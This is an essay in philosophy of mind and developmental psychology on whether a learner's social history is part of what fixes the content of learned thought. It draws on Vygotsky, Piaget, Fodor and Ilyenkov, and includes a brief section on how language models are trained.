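# Whether social interaction history fixes the content of learned cognition

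## What it would mean for social history to fix content

People learn most of what they know from or with other people. Parents teach children to count and to name things, and children learn to argue, plan and do much else from family, friends and teachers. Psychologists and philosophers disagree about what this history contributes to the mind. Some treat it only as a cause, so that a person's thoughts and abilities would be the same if they had come about in some other way. Others hold that past exchanges, or the community around the thinker, are part of what makes a thought the thought it is. Philosophers have debated this second view, called externalism, since the 1970s, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About the Mind* traces related ideas further back, to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein and the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky. In the last few years, philosophers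 have begun to ask the same question about AI systems that learn from human text.

Suppose a father teaches his two-year-old daughter to count. He touches the cups on the kitchen table one after another and says "one, two, three". She joins in, and when she skips "four", he takes her finger and starts again. They practise with cups, stairs and peas for about two years. One afternoon, when she is four, she counts the cups on the table by herself and thinks that there are seven. Her thought and her counting are part of her learned cognition, which is the thoughts, concepts and skills she has through learning and not from her initial make-up. The two years of counting with her father are part of her social interaction history.

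### Content, skill and carrier

The content of her thought consists of what it is about, the cups, and what she takes to be true of them, that there are seven. Because the thought has content, it can be true or false. If there is an eighth cup behind the milk, she is wrong. She could also hope or fear that there are seven cups, so the content is distinct from her attitude to it.

Counting is a skill. She has to say the words in a fixed order, give each cup one word and leave no cup out. She can do this well or badly, and she could do it without believing anything about how many cups there are. Real children learn the routine well before they understand it. The psychologist Dominic Gibson, in a piece for the OECD, notes that children often recite "one" to "ten" by their second birthday and typically need around two more years to learn what the words mean. A three-year-old may count five blocks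 correctly and then hand over a random handful when asked for four. The content doesn't require the skill either, since anyone who reads in a note that there are seven cups can think so without counting.

Something in the girl's brain carries the thought. Philosophers usually call this carrier the vehicle. Her father may also think that there are seven cups, but something in a different brain carries his thought. In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) compared people who grow up with the same language to bushes clipped into identical elephants. The bushes have the same outline, but the twigs inside are arranged differently. So agreement between two people, in what they say or even in what they think, shows little about how alike their brains are.

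Nobody doubts that the lessons changed the girl's brain and gave her a skill. An exact physical copy of her, however it came about, would presumably carry out the steps of counting as well as she does. Most of the dispute is about whether the copy would also be thinking that there are seven cups, which is much harder to say.

### Causing a thought and making it the thought it is

Even the claim that the lessons caused her knowledge of number needs evidence. Gibson (2020), in *Causal Effects of Parent Number Talk on Preschoolers’ Number Knowledge*, pointed out that parents' talk about number is clearly linked to children's later knowledge, but evidence that the talk causes the knowledge is scarce. A child who already likes numbers may draw more number talk out of her parents, and parents adjust their talk to what the child can do. Researchers can test whether the talk has an effect by getting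 some parents to talk more about number and comparing the children afterwards. They could not learn from such an experiment whether the talk is also part of what makes a thought a thought about seven.

Something can depend on its history causally or constitutively. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism About Mental Content* uses a mosquito bite to illustrate constitutive dependence. A surgeon with very fine instruments could make a mark exactly like a mosquito bite, but it would not be one, because a mosquito bite has to come from a mosquito. A tumour depends on its history causally. Radiation may cause it, but an identical tumour that arose for some other reason would still be cancer. If the girl's thought is like the tumour, her social history produced it, but it would have the same content had it arisen in another way. If it is like the bite, that history is part of what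 gives it its content.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalistic Approaches to Social Construction* (2008) makes the same distinction among things that societies make. People cause watches to exist, but an object with all the inner features of a watch could conceivably have lain on a heath without ever having had a maker. A cocktail party could not exist without people thinking it is one, if the philosopher John Searle is right that this is part of being a cocktail party. On the formal definition, people's activity constitutes something as a member of a kind when the activity is metaphysically necessary for it to belong to that kind, so that not even a freak accident could produce a member without it.

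All of this is compatible with the thought being in the girl's head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which a burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, even though the burn is on the skin. Externalists of this kind make a claim about what fixes a thought's identity, not its location.

The question of what fixes content is more than verbal, even though the surgeon's mark might itch just as much as the bite, because a thought's content settles whether the thinker is right or wrong. But if two people exactly alike inside would move and speak alike in the same circumstances, a difference in the content of their thoughts doesn't seem to help explain what they do. This is a serious worry, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Internalism and Externalism in the Philosophy of Mind and Language* lists it as one of the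 two main problems for externalists. The other is how people could know their own thoughts just by reflecting if part of what fixes those thoughts lies outside them.

Internalists deny that content depends constitutively on anything outside the thinker. They hold that content supervenes on a person's intrinsic properties, so there can be no difference in content without some difference inside. An internalist can accept every fact about the girl's upbringing, including that she would never have learned to count without her father. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2009 survey in which 51.1% of analytic philosophers accepted or leaned towards externalism and 20% endorsed internalism.

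### Four claims and two tests

"Social history fixes content" can mean at least four things. From the most modest to the boldest, they are:

- The causal claim: social history causes content. The lessons helped to bring it about that the girl can think that there are seven cups.
- The necessity claim: some content is impossible without a social history. Perhaps nobody who had grown up entirely alone could think that there are seven cups.
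- The duplicates claim: intrinsic duplicates, two thinkers exactly alike inside, can differ in content if their social histories or settings differ.
- Full determination: the same social history always yields the same content. Any learner who went through those two years would end up thinking what the girl thinks.

The claims are ordered by ambition, but a bolder claim does not always entail the milder ones. Whether the necessity claim entails the duplicates claim depends on what "impossible" means. It may mean only that human children never acquire the thought alone, much as watches never come into existence without watchmakers. An internalist can agree to that. It may also mean that nothing would count as the thought unless other people were somehow involved. Davidson held a view of this stronger sort about all thought, which he argued requires a second creature and surroundings that both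 share. The stronger reading entails the duplicates claim, since an exact copy of the girl with no social past would lack her thought. The duplicates claim does not entail the stronger reading, because two duplicates might differ in content when their communities differ, even if a hermit could have acquired either content alone.

Full determination of content by social history is compatible with internalism. If the same lessons always produced the same relevant brain structure, the same history would always yield the same content, and that content could still depend only on the brain.

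Testing the duplicates claim requires holding a person's internal state fixed while varying their history. Nobody can do this with real people, so philosophers use thought experiments, most famously Tyler Burge's patient who misunderstands the word "arthritis" and Davidson's Swampman, an exact replica of a man that comes into being by chance. A milder version uses the cups. Suppose the table holds six mugs and a glass tumbler, and two girls, identical down to the last molecule, each count the tumbler as a cup. Adults in the first girl's town call tumblers "cups" and adults in the second girl's town don't, though the matter has never come up at home. If the community's use of the word is part of what fixes the content, the first girl is right that there are seven cups and the second is mistaken, even though they are internally identical. An internalist would instead say that the girls share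 one thought, about drinking vessels in general, and that the second girl expresses it with a word her neighbours use more narrowly.

The test also assumes a clear line between inside and outside, usually the boundary of the body and brain. The philosopher Brie Gertler has argued that no way of drawing this line sorts the familiar positions correctly, and that philosophers should drop the dispute for better-defined questions.

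A test of full determination holds the history fixed and varies the learner. If the girl's brother and her parrot had heard every lesson she did, few people would credit the parrot with the thought that there are seven cups, whatever words it had picked up. A defender of full determination therefore has to state which learners the claim covers, and the narrower the range, the more of the result may be due to the learners' own make-up. The claim also concerns only contents, so the brother and sister may be quite different inside, like Quine's bushes, which are trimmed into the same elephant shape but have different twigs.

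Holding social history fixed across children is hard because parents respond to each child differently. If parents adjust their number talk to what a child already knows, as Gibson reports, then a sibling who learns faster gets different lessons from the same parents, and the two children have different social histories.

### Social without a past, and a past without other people

"Social history" combines two ideas, since content might depend on a thinker's past without depending on other people. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain why many philosophers appeal to the past. Flies trigger a certain state in a frog's brain, and occasionally a bee does too. If the state simply represented whatever triggers it, it would represent "fly or bee", and the frog could never be mistaken. But a state that cannot be wrong does not represent anything. A common solution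 is to say that the state has the function of tracking flies because evolution or learning selected it for doing so, which makes it an error when a bee triggers it. Content then depends on history, but no frog needs to have taught another anything. Similarly, a castaway child who learned by trial and error to match shells to fingers would have this kind of history without having been taught.

Content might instead depend only on the thinker's present community. In the tumbler case, perhaps all that matters is how the people around the girl use "cup" now. Taken strictly, this would mean that the content of her thoughts changed overnight if her family moved to the other town. Externalists tend to avoid that result. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, many externalist theories hold that a traveller's concepts depend partly on how long the traveller has lived in each place,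 so history still matters to some extent.

De Jaegher, Di Paolo and Gallagher (2010), in *Can social interaction constitute social cognition?*, distinguish three roles that interaction can play while it is happening: contextual, enabling and constitutive. They argue that processes between people can complement and even replace mechanisms inside each person. When father and daughter count together, and he keeps the place while she supplies the words, one could well describe the counting as something the pair does. But that claim is about a shared activity, and it would take a further argument to draw a conclusion about the content of what she thinks alone two years later.

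### How a language model learns, and from whom

A language model is an AI system that learns to predict text. It is a neural network, made of many simple connected units, and training gradually adjusts the numerical weights on the connections to reduce error. Millière and Buckner describe two stages. In pretraining, the network processes text and code, often trillions of words, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point it computes a probability for every possible next token given the ones before, P(tokenᵢ | token₁, …, tokenᵢ₋₁). After "To be or not to", it might give "be" the highest probability. The pretrained network can continue a text plausibly but cannot reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation. In post-training, developers train it further on prompts paired with good responses, and then on people's rankings of responses, so that it comes to favour helpful,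 honest and harmless ones. Developers also reward models for completing tasks. If such a system has content, patterns of activity in the network carry it. Millière and Buckner warn against concluding that a trained model only predicts tokens because that was its pretraining objective.

The way such a system was trained might count as its social history. Anthropic says it trained Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two 2026 configurations of a single model, partly on material that is publicly available online and partly on datasets, some of them private. It also used synthetic data, which other models had produced. Anthropic then used post-training to try to make the model an assistant whose behaviour fits the values in a document it calls Claude's constitution. The company also has crowd workers choose between responses and probe its models for weaknesses.

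These kinds of training are social to different degrees. People wrote most of the internet text for one another, and the model took no part in the exchange, so it is more like a child who overhears a conversation than one whose father takes her finger. A worker who prefers one response to another is reacting to something a model produced, which is closer to correction. Synthetic data comes from others only if other models count as others. When a program automatically scores the model's attempts at a task, nobody else is directly involved in that learning history, much like the castaway's.

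Pretraining text, unlike the father, does not adjust to the learner. A developer can train two different networks on exactly the same text, so in practice that part of the history can be held fixed while the learner varies. Post-training history is harder to hold fixed, because the responses that people rank are often the model's own and so depend on the learner.

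## Vygotsky's account of how shared activity becomes individual thought

Vygotsky (1896–1934) believed that children first think with other people and only later think in the same way alone. In his view, the girl's counting began as something she and her father did together. In *Genesis of Higher Mental Functions* (1931), he stated as a general law that every higher mental function appears twice, first between people and then within the child. He used the term for abilities such as paying attention on purpose, using a method to remember things, forming concepts and controlling one's own actions.

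Vygotsky called the change from shared to individual activity internalisation. *Internalization of Higher Psychological Functions*, a chapter published in English in 1978, long after his death, defines it as the internal reconstruction of an external operation. He chose "reconstruction" because he did not think the shared activity simply moves inside. To count alone, the girl has to do her father's part as well as her own, and she may keep track of her place with her eyes or by pushing each cup aside. Vygotsky added that the change takes a long time and that many activities never lose their outward supports, such as the fingers many adults still use to count.

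To support his law, Vygotsky has to show that the child makes the later ability out of the earlier exchange, not just that the exchange comes first. Parents carry children before the children can walk, but nobody thinks that walking is internalised carrying. His account therefore depends heavily on the steps between the exchange and the ability.

### From a failed grasp to a sign

Vygotsky's main example is pointing. A baby reaches for a toy that is too far away, trying only to grasp it. His mother takes his outstretched hand to mean that he wants the toy, and she brings it to him. In time the baby connects the movement with the whole situation, including what his mother does, and starts to direct it at her. He no longer has to strain towards the toy, so the movement shrinks to a small gesture. Vygotsky concluded that the baby is the last person to understand his own gesture. Vygotsky offered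 this example as an illustration, without observations of particular babies.

Pointing is a simple sign. Vygotsky used "sign" for anything people use to direct their own or somebody else's behaviour, including words and a knot tied as a reminder. He compared signs to tools because people use both to get things done indirectly. Unlike a hammer, which changes the nail, a knot in a handkerchief changes only what its owner does. Liu (2020), in *Re-understanding Vygotsky's Psycholinguistics*, argues that English readers have made too much of the comparison. *Mind in Society*, the collection containing the chapter on internalisation, left out a remark in which Vygotsky limited the comparison to a logical relation between the two concepts.

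Vygotsky thought that people use signs on one another before they use them on themselves. In this he followed the French psychologist Pierre Janet, who thought that words began as commands. A father says "wait" when his daughter reaches for a hot pan, and a year later she says "wait" to herself and pulls back her hand. Vygotsky thought that reasoning develops similarly. Children first give reasons because another child disputes what they say, and later they can raise the objection themselves. In his view, arguing creates the capacity for reflection rather than merely exercising one that children already have.

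### Talking aloud to oneself

Before children can think a word like "wait" silently, they say it aloud to nobody in particular. The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget recorded this talk in the 1920s and called it egocentric speech; later psychologists usually call it private speech. By his count it made up 44 to 47 per cent of what children said in their seventh year, and he thought the share was higher in younger children. He thought young children talked this way because they do not yet adopt other people's points of view. In his view, their running commentary on what they are doing has no use and dies out at around seven or eight, when they begin to want to work with others.

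In *Thinking and Speaking*, an abridged translation of his preface to the 1932 Russian edition of Piaget's first two books, Vygotsky argued that talking to themselves helps children to think. He organised activities much like Piaget's but added obstacles. A child about to draw, for example, would find no paper, or no pencil of the right colour. The share of self-directed talk was almost double both Piaget's figure and Vygotsky's own figure for children who met no obstacles. One child, unable to find a blue pencil, told himself that he could use the red one and wet it to make it darker. Another, aged five and a half, was drawing a tram when his pencil broke. He muttered "It's broken", switched to watercolours and painted a tram that had been in an accident.

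In the tram example, the child's remark seems to have changed the picture. Vygotsky also noticed that children at first talked at the end of an action or at a turning point, and later began to talk before they acted, as if planning. Older children often looked at the problem in silence and then solved it. When he asked what they had been thinking, their answers resembled what the younger ones had said aloud. He inferred that the talk does not die out but "goes underground" and becomes inner speech, or silent talk to oneself. He compared the change to a child who stops counting on her fingers and starts counting in her head.

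Self-directed talk also becomes harder for others to follow as it becomes rarer. Vygotsky (1934), in *Thinking and Speech*, reported that it hardly differs from ordinary talk at three and differs most at seven. If it were a leftover from a less social stage, it should become easier to follow as the child grows more social. He argued that people leave out what their listener already knows, and when they talk to themselves the listener knows nearly everything. If someone hears a crash and asks what fell, "the clock" is a complete answer. Similarly, a person thinking alone already knows the topic and needs only the new part.

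### Changing the child's audience

Vygotsky then designed experiments to decide between the two theories. If children talk to themselves because they are not yet social enough, they should do it more when nobody is there to make social demands on them. If self-directed talk has only partly separated from talk to others, it should fade when children lose their audience. He measured each child's self-directed talk in an ordinary group and again in changed conditions.

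In one series of experiments, Vygotsky put children among others who were deaf or spoke a different language, so that they could not believe the others understood them. Self-directed talk fell to zero in most cases and by an average factor of eight in the rest. In another series, he put a child among strangers, at a table in a corner, or alone in a room. The average ratio of self-directed talk in ordinary conditions to that in the changed conditions was six to one. In the last, he seated children in a large hall far from the others, drowned out their voices with an orchestra or other loud noise, or told them to speak only in a whisper. The ratio was 5.4 to one.

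These effects are large, but Vygotsky did not report how many children he tested, and some of the conditions are weak tests. A child among strangers may be shy, and a child told to whisper would be quieter under any theory. The experiment with deaf and foreign-language children is the most informative, because the children being tested still had company and did the same activities as before. It suggests that children of this age talk to themselves mainly when they believe somebody could understand them.

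Piaget could fit that result into his own theory. He read Vygotsky's criticism only decades later, in manuscript, and in *Comments on Vygotsky's critical remarks* (Piaget, 1962) he wrote of his sadness at discovering it long after Vygotsky's death. He explained that by egocentrism he had meant a failure to tell one's own point of view from other people's, not a solitary stage before relations with others. A child who assumes that everyone understands her mumbling is egocentric in this sense, and might well stop when it becomes obvious that nobody does. Piaget accepted that speech begins as communication and later divides into talk for others and talk for oneself, but not that both kinds are equally socialised. Obukhova (2016) writes that nobody now thinks Vygotsky demolished Piaget's theory.

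Later research has given Vygotsky more support on what happens to private speech. Lawrence Kohlberg, Judy Yaeger and Elsebet Hjertholm, in *Private Speech: Four Studies and a Review of Theories* (1968), found that it rises and then falls with age, and that it peaks earlier in brighter children. This pattern is hard to explain if private speech is only a sign of immaturity. It makes more sense if children learn to use private speech and then learn to do it silently, though a rise and fall in audible speech cannot by itself show that the same activity continues in silence.

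### What a child can do with help

If children learn to do alone what they first do with others, a test of what a child can do alone will miss what she is still learning. In *The Problem of Teaching and Mental Development at School Age*, which appeared in a new English translation in 2017, Vygotsky imagined two children who both solve the problems typical of seven-year-olds. An examiner then helps them with leading questions, examples and demonstrations. With this help, one child can solve problems meant for nine-year-olds, while the other gets only as far as seven and a half. Vygotsky called the distance between what a child can do alone and what she can do with help the zone of proximal development. It is two years for the first child and six months for the second.

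Vygotsky expected children to do tomorrow on their own what they can do today with help, so he concluded that good teaching runs ahead of development. He distinguished such teaching from lessons that only add a skill. Learning to type gives an adult a skill but changes little else, whereas learning to write starts a series of further mental changes in a child. What a child can do with help also depends on the helper, so the zone of proximal development is not a fixed quantity like the child's height.

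David Wood, Jerome Bruner and Gail Ross studied such help in *The Role of Tutoring in Problem Solving* (1976). A tutor helped children aged three to five build a pyramid from interlocking wooden blocks, letting each child do as much as possible and stepping in when the child got stuck. Much of the tutor's work with the youngest children was keeping them interested and showing them how the pieces fitted. Older children could make more use of spoken hints. Wood, Bruner and Ross called this kind of help scaffolding, a term now common among teachers. They described how tutoring works but did not compare the children with an untutored group, so the study does not show how much the tutoring added to what the children would have worked out alone.

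### Brothers and Archimedes

The father's counting lessons at the kitchen table and a teacher's arithmetic lessons are both social, but Vygotsky thought they produce concepts in different ways. Everyday concepts start from experience and become more general, while school-taught concepts, which he called scientific, start from a definition within a system and only gradually connect with particular things. In the chapter of *Thinking and Speech* on school learning, he compared the concept of a brother with Archimedes' law, which concerns the upward push of a liquid on an object placed in it. A schoolchild may have had a brother all her life and still struggle to define the word, yet she can recite Archimedes' law and may have little idea how it applies to her bath.

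His colleague Shif tested schoolchildren on both kinds. She told them stories with pictures and stopped at "because" or "although" for them to finish the sentence. Some sentences came from everyday life ("Kolya went to the movie theater because ...") and others from the children's social science lessons. The table gives the percentage of sentences they completed.

| Sentence | Second grade | Fourth grade |
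|---|---|---|
| "Because", from lessons | 79.7 | 81.8 |
| "Because", everyday | 59.0 | 81.3 |
| "Although", from lessons | 21.3 | 79.5 |
| "Although", everyday | 16.2 | 65.5 |

Second-graders completed sentences about their lessons better than sentences about everyday topics such as trips to the cinema, which is a little surprising. Vygotsky's explanation was that they had worked through the lesson material with a teacher, who asked them for reasons and corrected their answers, and that this practice later improved their everyday reasoning. The figures fit his explanation, but everyday reasoning might have improved over two years anyway, and a child can complete a sentence from a lesson by remembering the teacher's words. Vygotsky himself warned that when teachers try to teach concepts directly, children learn only empty words.

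He also argued that a word's meaning keeps changing after a child learns to use it. In one experiment, an adult and a child agreed to call a dog "cow", and the adult asked whether it had horns. The child answered that if it was called a cow, it must have little horns. Vygotsky thought that young children treat a thing's name as one of its features, and that they separate word, meaning and object only later. If he is right, a child and her father can use "cow" for the same animals while thinking of them differently, so learning a word from somebody is only the start of sharing that person's concept.

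### What the learner adds

The dog with little horns was the child's own idea, since no adult had taught it. The American psychologist Barbara Rogoff objects to the word "internalisation" partly because it suggests that something passes from outside the learner to inside. In her view, people change by taking part in activities and then take part differently the next time, transforming whatever they take over. Vygotsky partly shared this view, writing that the move inward changes the structure of the process and that children rework even the concepts they learn at school. But he also described the mechanism of the higher functions as "a copy from the social". Rogoff's objection counts against the idea of a copy, but has little effect on his claim about where the functions come from.

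Alexei Leontiev, who had worked with Vygotsky, changed a different part of the account. He put less weight on signs and more on what people do with things for common purposes. Stetsenko (2023), in *Cultural-Historical Activity Theory and its Contemporary Import*, treats Leontiev's work as the next step in the same approach and describes its central idea as mind growing out of shared practical activity. When the girl helps to lay the table for seven people, she has to put out enough cups or somebody goes without. If Leontiev's emphasis is right, she learns about number at least as much from this as from the word "seven". A theory about words alone would leave out a large part of her social history.

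The American psychologist Michael Tomasello asks what children must already be like for shared activity to shape their thought. He thinks humans have a special capacity for shared intentionality, which means pursuing a goal or attending to something together, with each person aware that the other is doing so too. Babies of about a year old point at a passing dog just to share their interest in it, and they also point to show people where something is. This is a problem for Vygotsky's claim that pointing begins as a failed attempt to grasp something, since a baby can point at the dog without wanting it. Captive apes learn to point at food for human keepers, but according to Tomasello they do not point simply to share or inform. If so, a mother's helpful response can explain human pointing only if the baby already has some interest in sharing attention with her.

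Vygotsky did allow for a natural basis for thought, writing that "culture creates nothing, it only modifies natural data." Van der Veer and van IJzendoorn (1985), in *Vygotsky's Theory of the Higher Psychological Processes*, argue that he separated lower and higher processes too sharply and was wrong to treat the lower ones as natural and passive. The babies Tomasello describes point things out to other people long before they can hold a conversation, and this behavior is hard to place on either side of Vygotsky's division.

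### Fodor's objection that learners need the concept first

The American philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that nobody can learn a basic concept, from other people or otherwise. Suppose a girl learns what "cup" means by guessing and checking. She guesses that it means an open vessel for drinking from and tests the guess against the things her father calls cups. But to make that guess, she must already be able to think of open vessels for drinking from, so her father has given her a word for a concept she already had. If all concept learning is like this, social history cannot create concepts, though it can supply names for them and perhaps prompt people to use them.

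Fodor had applied a similar idea to Vygotsky in a 1972 review. According to Mikhailov's *L. S. Vygotsky: Journey to the West* (2023), Fodor proposed that the brain has its own internal code and that learning to speak means learning to translate between this code and a public language. Mikhailov answers that if children only need to build a translator, it is strange that they take years to do so. This reply is suggestive at most, since Fodor could say that the translator is complicated.

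Children can recite the number words long before they understand them, which suggests that they don't start by matching each word to a ready-made concept. The psychologist Susan Carey has argued that the memorised list helps them form the concepts. They learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean, notice that each next word goes with one more thing, and extend the pattern to the rest of the list. Fodor's defenders reply that a child who notices this must already have the idea of one more. They may be right, but a child can have that idea without having the concept of seven. Fodor himself accepted that people can build complex concepts out of simpler ones, but he thought that most concepts expressed by single words are not built this way. Much of the disagreement is about whether that is true.

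Fodor also attacked Vygotsky's view that children and adults can use a word for the same things but mean something different by it. He said that if this were so, they would be speaking different languages. He also argued that shared reference can't explain how a father can tell his daughter that witches fly on broomsticks, because there are no witches to refer to. This is a fair objection to a theory that explains communication by shared reference alone. But Fodor's own suggestion, that a child's concepts are a rough sketch of the adult's network, seems fairly close to Vygotsky's idea that meanings develop.

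### Thinking without words

Vygotsky's critics can also point to adults who think well with little or no language. Evelina Fedorenko, Steven Piantadosi and Edward Gibson review the evidence in *Language Is Primarily a Tool for Communication Rather than Thought* (2024). Some people with severe aphasia, a loss of language caused by brain damage, can still do arithmetic, solve logic problems and work out what other people believe. In healthy people, the brain areas that process language are not much involved in many such tasks.

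People also differ in how much inner speech they report. Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan (2024), in *Not Everybody Has an Inner Voice*, found that adults who reported little inner speech did worse at remembering words and at judging whether the names of pictured objects rhymed. They were no worse at switching between tasks, which is surprising if people control their attention mainly by talking to themselves. Some of them may have kept track of the tasks in other ways.

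Vygotsky believed that word and thought become a unity in adults' verbal thinking, and that a thought is completed in words, not merely expressed in them. He did not think all thinking is verbal. He described a stage at which babies already think but do not yet speak, and he credited apes with intelligence unconnected with speech. The aphasia findings count against extending his view of verbal thinking to arithmetic and logic in general, but much less against his claim about development. People with aphasia typically lost language after decades of using it, and a skill they learned by talking may no longer depend on talk. Fedorenko, Piantadosi and Gibson themselves regard language as a powerful way of passing on knowledge.

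But this defence makes Vygotsky's account harder to test. If inner speech can disappear without trace from a mature skill, evidence from adults can never show that the skill did not begin as speech. A defender of Vygotsky has to study children, or people who grew up without much language, and say in advance what they should be unable to do.

### Which of the four claims follows

The causal claim has the most support. Children talk to themselves more when a task becomes difficult, and this talk seems to depend on a sense of being understood. It turns silent at about the age when they can plan silently. These patterns would be expected if exchanges with others helped form how children think alone. The evidence is stronger for skills such as planning than for the content of particular thoughts.

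Vygotsky also believed a version of the necessity claim. He wrote that some developmental processes would not arise without teaching, and compared them to speech, which children do not acquire if they never hear it. This would mean that no human child in fact develops these processes alone, which an internalist can accept. Testing this claim requires people whose social experience was missing or very different, such as the deafblind pupils at Zagorsk or the Central Asian villagers whom Vygotsky's colleague Alexander Luria visited. Vygotsky did not separately argue that other people must somehow be involved for anything to count as one of these thoughts.

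Vygotsky argued only that the higher functions have a social origin. This does not establish the duplicates claim, that an exact copy of the girl with no past could not really count, because a thing's origin need not be part of what it is. Radiation can cause a tumour, for example, without being part of what makes it a tumour. Some of his remarks do imply the duplicates claim if read literally. He wrote that the "entire nature" of the higher functions is social, and that to say what a form of behaviour is means to disclose its origin. The closest he came to a test case is the pointing baby. Suppose two identical babies stretch out their hands, one watched by his mother and the other alone. Only the first baby's movement means anything to anybody. But by Vygotsky's description, neither baby yet understands it as pointing, and by the time one of them does, the two are no longer alike inside.

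Vygotsky's account does not fit the view that social interaction history fully determines what a child learns to think. In his example, the same leading questions help one child solve problems two years above his current level and help another only six months above.

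## The argument that a mind consists in socially shared activity

A chess player depends on other people in two ways. Somebody taught her the game, and those lessons are a cause of her castling, but she would castle in the same way if she had learned by watching strangers in a park. She also depends on the people who invented the game and keep it going, because the game is part of what castling is. Without it, she could slide a wooden king two squares and put a rook beside it, but she would not be castling.

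Vygotsky wrote mostly about how other people help to form a child's mind. Some Soviet philosophers after him, above all Evald Ilyenkov (1924–1979), also thought that a mind is partly made of practices that people share.

### Spoons, coins and the ideal

Ilyenkov called the meaning that things have in human life "the ideal". In *Problems of Dialectical Materialism* (1977), he defined it as a form of human activity that people meet in a thing, and described it as "a kind of stamp impressed on the substance of nature" by social life. He did not mean anything perfect, and he objected to using the word for whatever exists only in somebody's mind.

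A spoon, for example, is for eating soup because people make and use it for that, and a description of its weight, shape and chemical composition would not include this purpose. Ilyenkov pointed out that babies are born needing food but not needing to eat it with a spoon at a table, a need he thought no more inborn than grammar or the rules of chess. A child who learns to use a spoon is therefore learning how people eat. Bakhurst and Padden (1991) make the same point in *The Meshcheryakov Experiment* when they write that learning to handle a physical object as a spoon means taking over a small part of human culture.

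Ilyenkov's main example was money. The philosopher Immanuel Kant had contrasted a hundred talers (Prussian coins) in his pocket with a hundred talers in his imagination. Karl Marx replied that real money also depends on imagination, but a shared one, since people who have never used paper money would laugh at a traveller who offered them some. Ilyenkov added that a gold coin can represent the value of a hundred tins of boot polish even though it contains no polish and the shopkeeper may have no idea how money works. The coin's value lies in what people do with coins, not in the metal or in the shopkeeper's head. Ilyenkov accepted that this value would not exist without thinking people.

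Ilyenkov extended this theory from objects such as spoons and coins to minds by arguing that children become conscious, and acquire a will, because they have to live among such objects. A hungry child wants to grab the food, but the adults expect her to use the spoon, so she has to control her hand by a rule that does not come from her body. Ilyenkov thought she can do this only if she learns to look at herself as if through other people's eyes. This is a suggestive account of self-control, but even if the spoon's meaning is public, her thought about the spoon might still be a private state that this meaning merely caused.

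Felix Mikhailov (1930–2006), a friend of Ilyenkov's and not the Mikhailov who defended Vygotsky against Fodor, rejected this picture of a private state. He called the mind-body problem a pseudo-problem that arises only for people who begin with a body that has sensations and ignore the person's dealings with the world. Ivanov (2019), in *The mind-body problem and the problem of the ideal*, thinks this dismissal was too quick. The problem troubles people who believe both that experience has a subjective side and that the brain produces it, and they need an argument before they give it up. People who simply identify thoughts with bodily processes don't have this problem.

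### Four premises

The philosopher David Bakhurst, who met Mikhailov in Moscow in 1980, has done much to explain these ideas to English-speaking readers. He has defended a view of this kind under the name "strong culturalism", on which culture is part of what makes up a human mind and not just an influence on it. Bakhurst and Padden set out four tenets of the Soviet tradition behind it:

- Mental life exists in the forms of its expression. To exercise a mental function is to engage in certain kinds of activity, and these activities have social significance.
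- Language is social, because nobody can communicate without a set of shared meanings.
- These shared meanings make up a culture, which really exists, in the form of a community's practices.
- A child becomes a conscious being only by taking over, or internalising, these activities.

If all four are true, thinking means doing kinds of things that exist only within social practices, and a child gets a mind by learning to do them.

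Bakhurst (2022), in *Philosophy, activity, life*, explains the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's analysis of intentional action with an example that shows why someone might place mental life in activity. A man on a railway platform is putting coins into a machine. When asked why, he says he is buying a ticket, and when asked why again, he says he is going to Ottawa to see friends. He knows this without having to watch himself. Bakhurst concludes that the man's intention is present in the movement itself, rather than being a separate inner event that directs his hand. The intention also depends on a social practice, because nobody could intend to buy a ticket in a world without fares.

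However, an intention can exist even when the activity fails. Bakhurst adapts a case from Anscombe in which he imagines writing on a whiteboard blindfolded, with a pen that has run dry. He intends to write a paragraph but writes nothing. A defender of the first tenet can reply that he could not even intend to write if people had no practice of writing. This seems right, and it is enough for thoughts about tickets, paragraphs and castling. It is less convincing for a baby reaching for a toy, who seems to intend something without relying on any practice, or for a toothache. Ilyenkov himself did not count passing sensations, such as the feeling of weight in a tired arm, as ideal. The premise is therefore most plausible for thoughts that involve concepts.

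The claim that language needs shared meanings is less controversial, but it applies to thought only if thought needs language. Bakhurst and Padden partly avoid this difficulty by treating language as only one of the relevant activities, and not the most basic. A further argument would apply to thought directly. Thinking can be correct or incorrect, and on this argument only a community can set and enforce standards of correctness. In an interview with Richard Marshall, *Soviet Philosophy and then some*, Bakhurst attributes versions of this argument to Davidson and Robert Brandom but doubts that Ilyenkov should be read this way.

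Shared meanings might exist as practices, or they might just be similar ideas in many heads. Ilyenkov objected to the second view that when many people's wills collide, the result may be something none of them had in mind. Most speakers of a language could not state its rules of grammar, which shows that no single speaker's conscious ideas contain the grammar. But it does not show that a practice is anything more than many people's habits and the ways they affect one another, which an individualist could accept.

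Ilyenkov's account also looks circular, because it makes thought depend on practices that themselves depend on people who can think. This is not a problem for any particular child, because adults were there first. For the first human beings, thought and practice would have had to develop together from something simpler than either. That is possible, but it means that some of what came before fully human thought already resembled it a little.

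The last tenet is the hardest to believe as it stands, because a newborn who is hungry or in pain is surely conscious. Ilyenkov cited the deafblind pupils at Zagorsk as proof that nothing in the human mind is inborn, but Bakhurst and Padden call his case weak, since the pupils' progress is equally compatible with inborn faculties that had lacked stimulation. In his later work, Bakhurst grants that babies and animals have some knowledge of what they are doing, and claims only that a child needs language to have a rich and unified conception of the world and a correspondingly rich inner life. This version is much easier to accept, but it is no longer a claim about how a child becomes conscious.

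### Lessons and the game

A critic may object that the argument confuses what causes a mind with what constitutes it. Ilyenkov did conflate the two when he wrote that the higher mental functions are internalised social activity "in their genesis and in their essence", as though their origin settled their nature. Bakhurst had a similar complaint as a young man. He told Marshall that at a 1983 seminar in Moscow he argued that some of Ilyenkov's claims about the social foundations of mind were either trivially true or plainly false. For instance, it is trivial that children learn from adults, and false that a creature with no society has no mental life of any kind.

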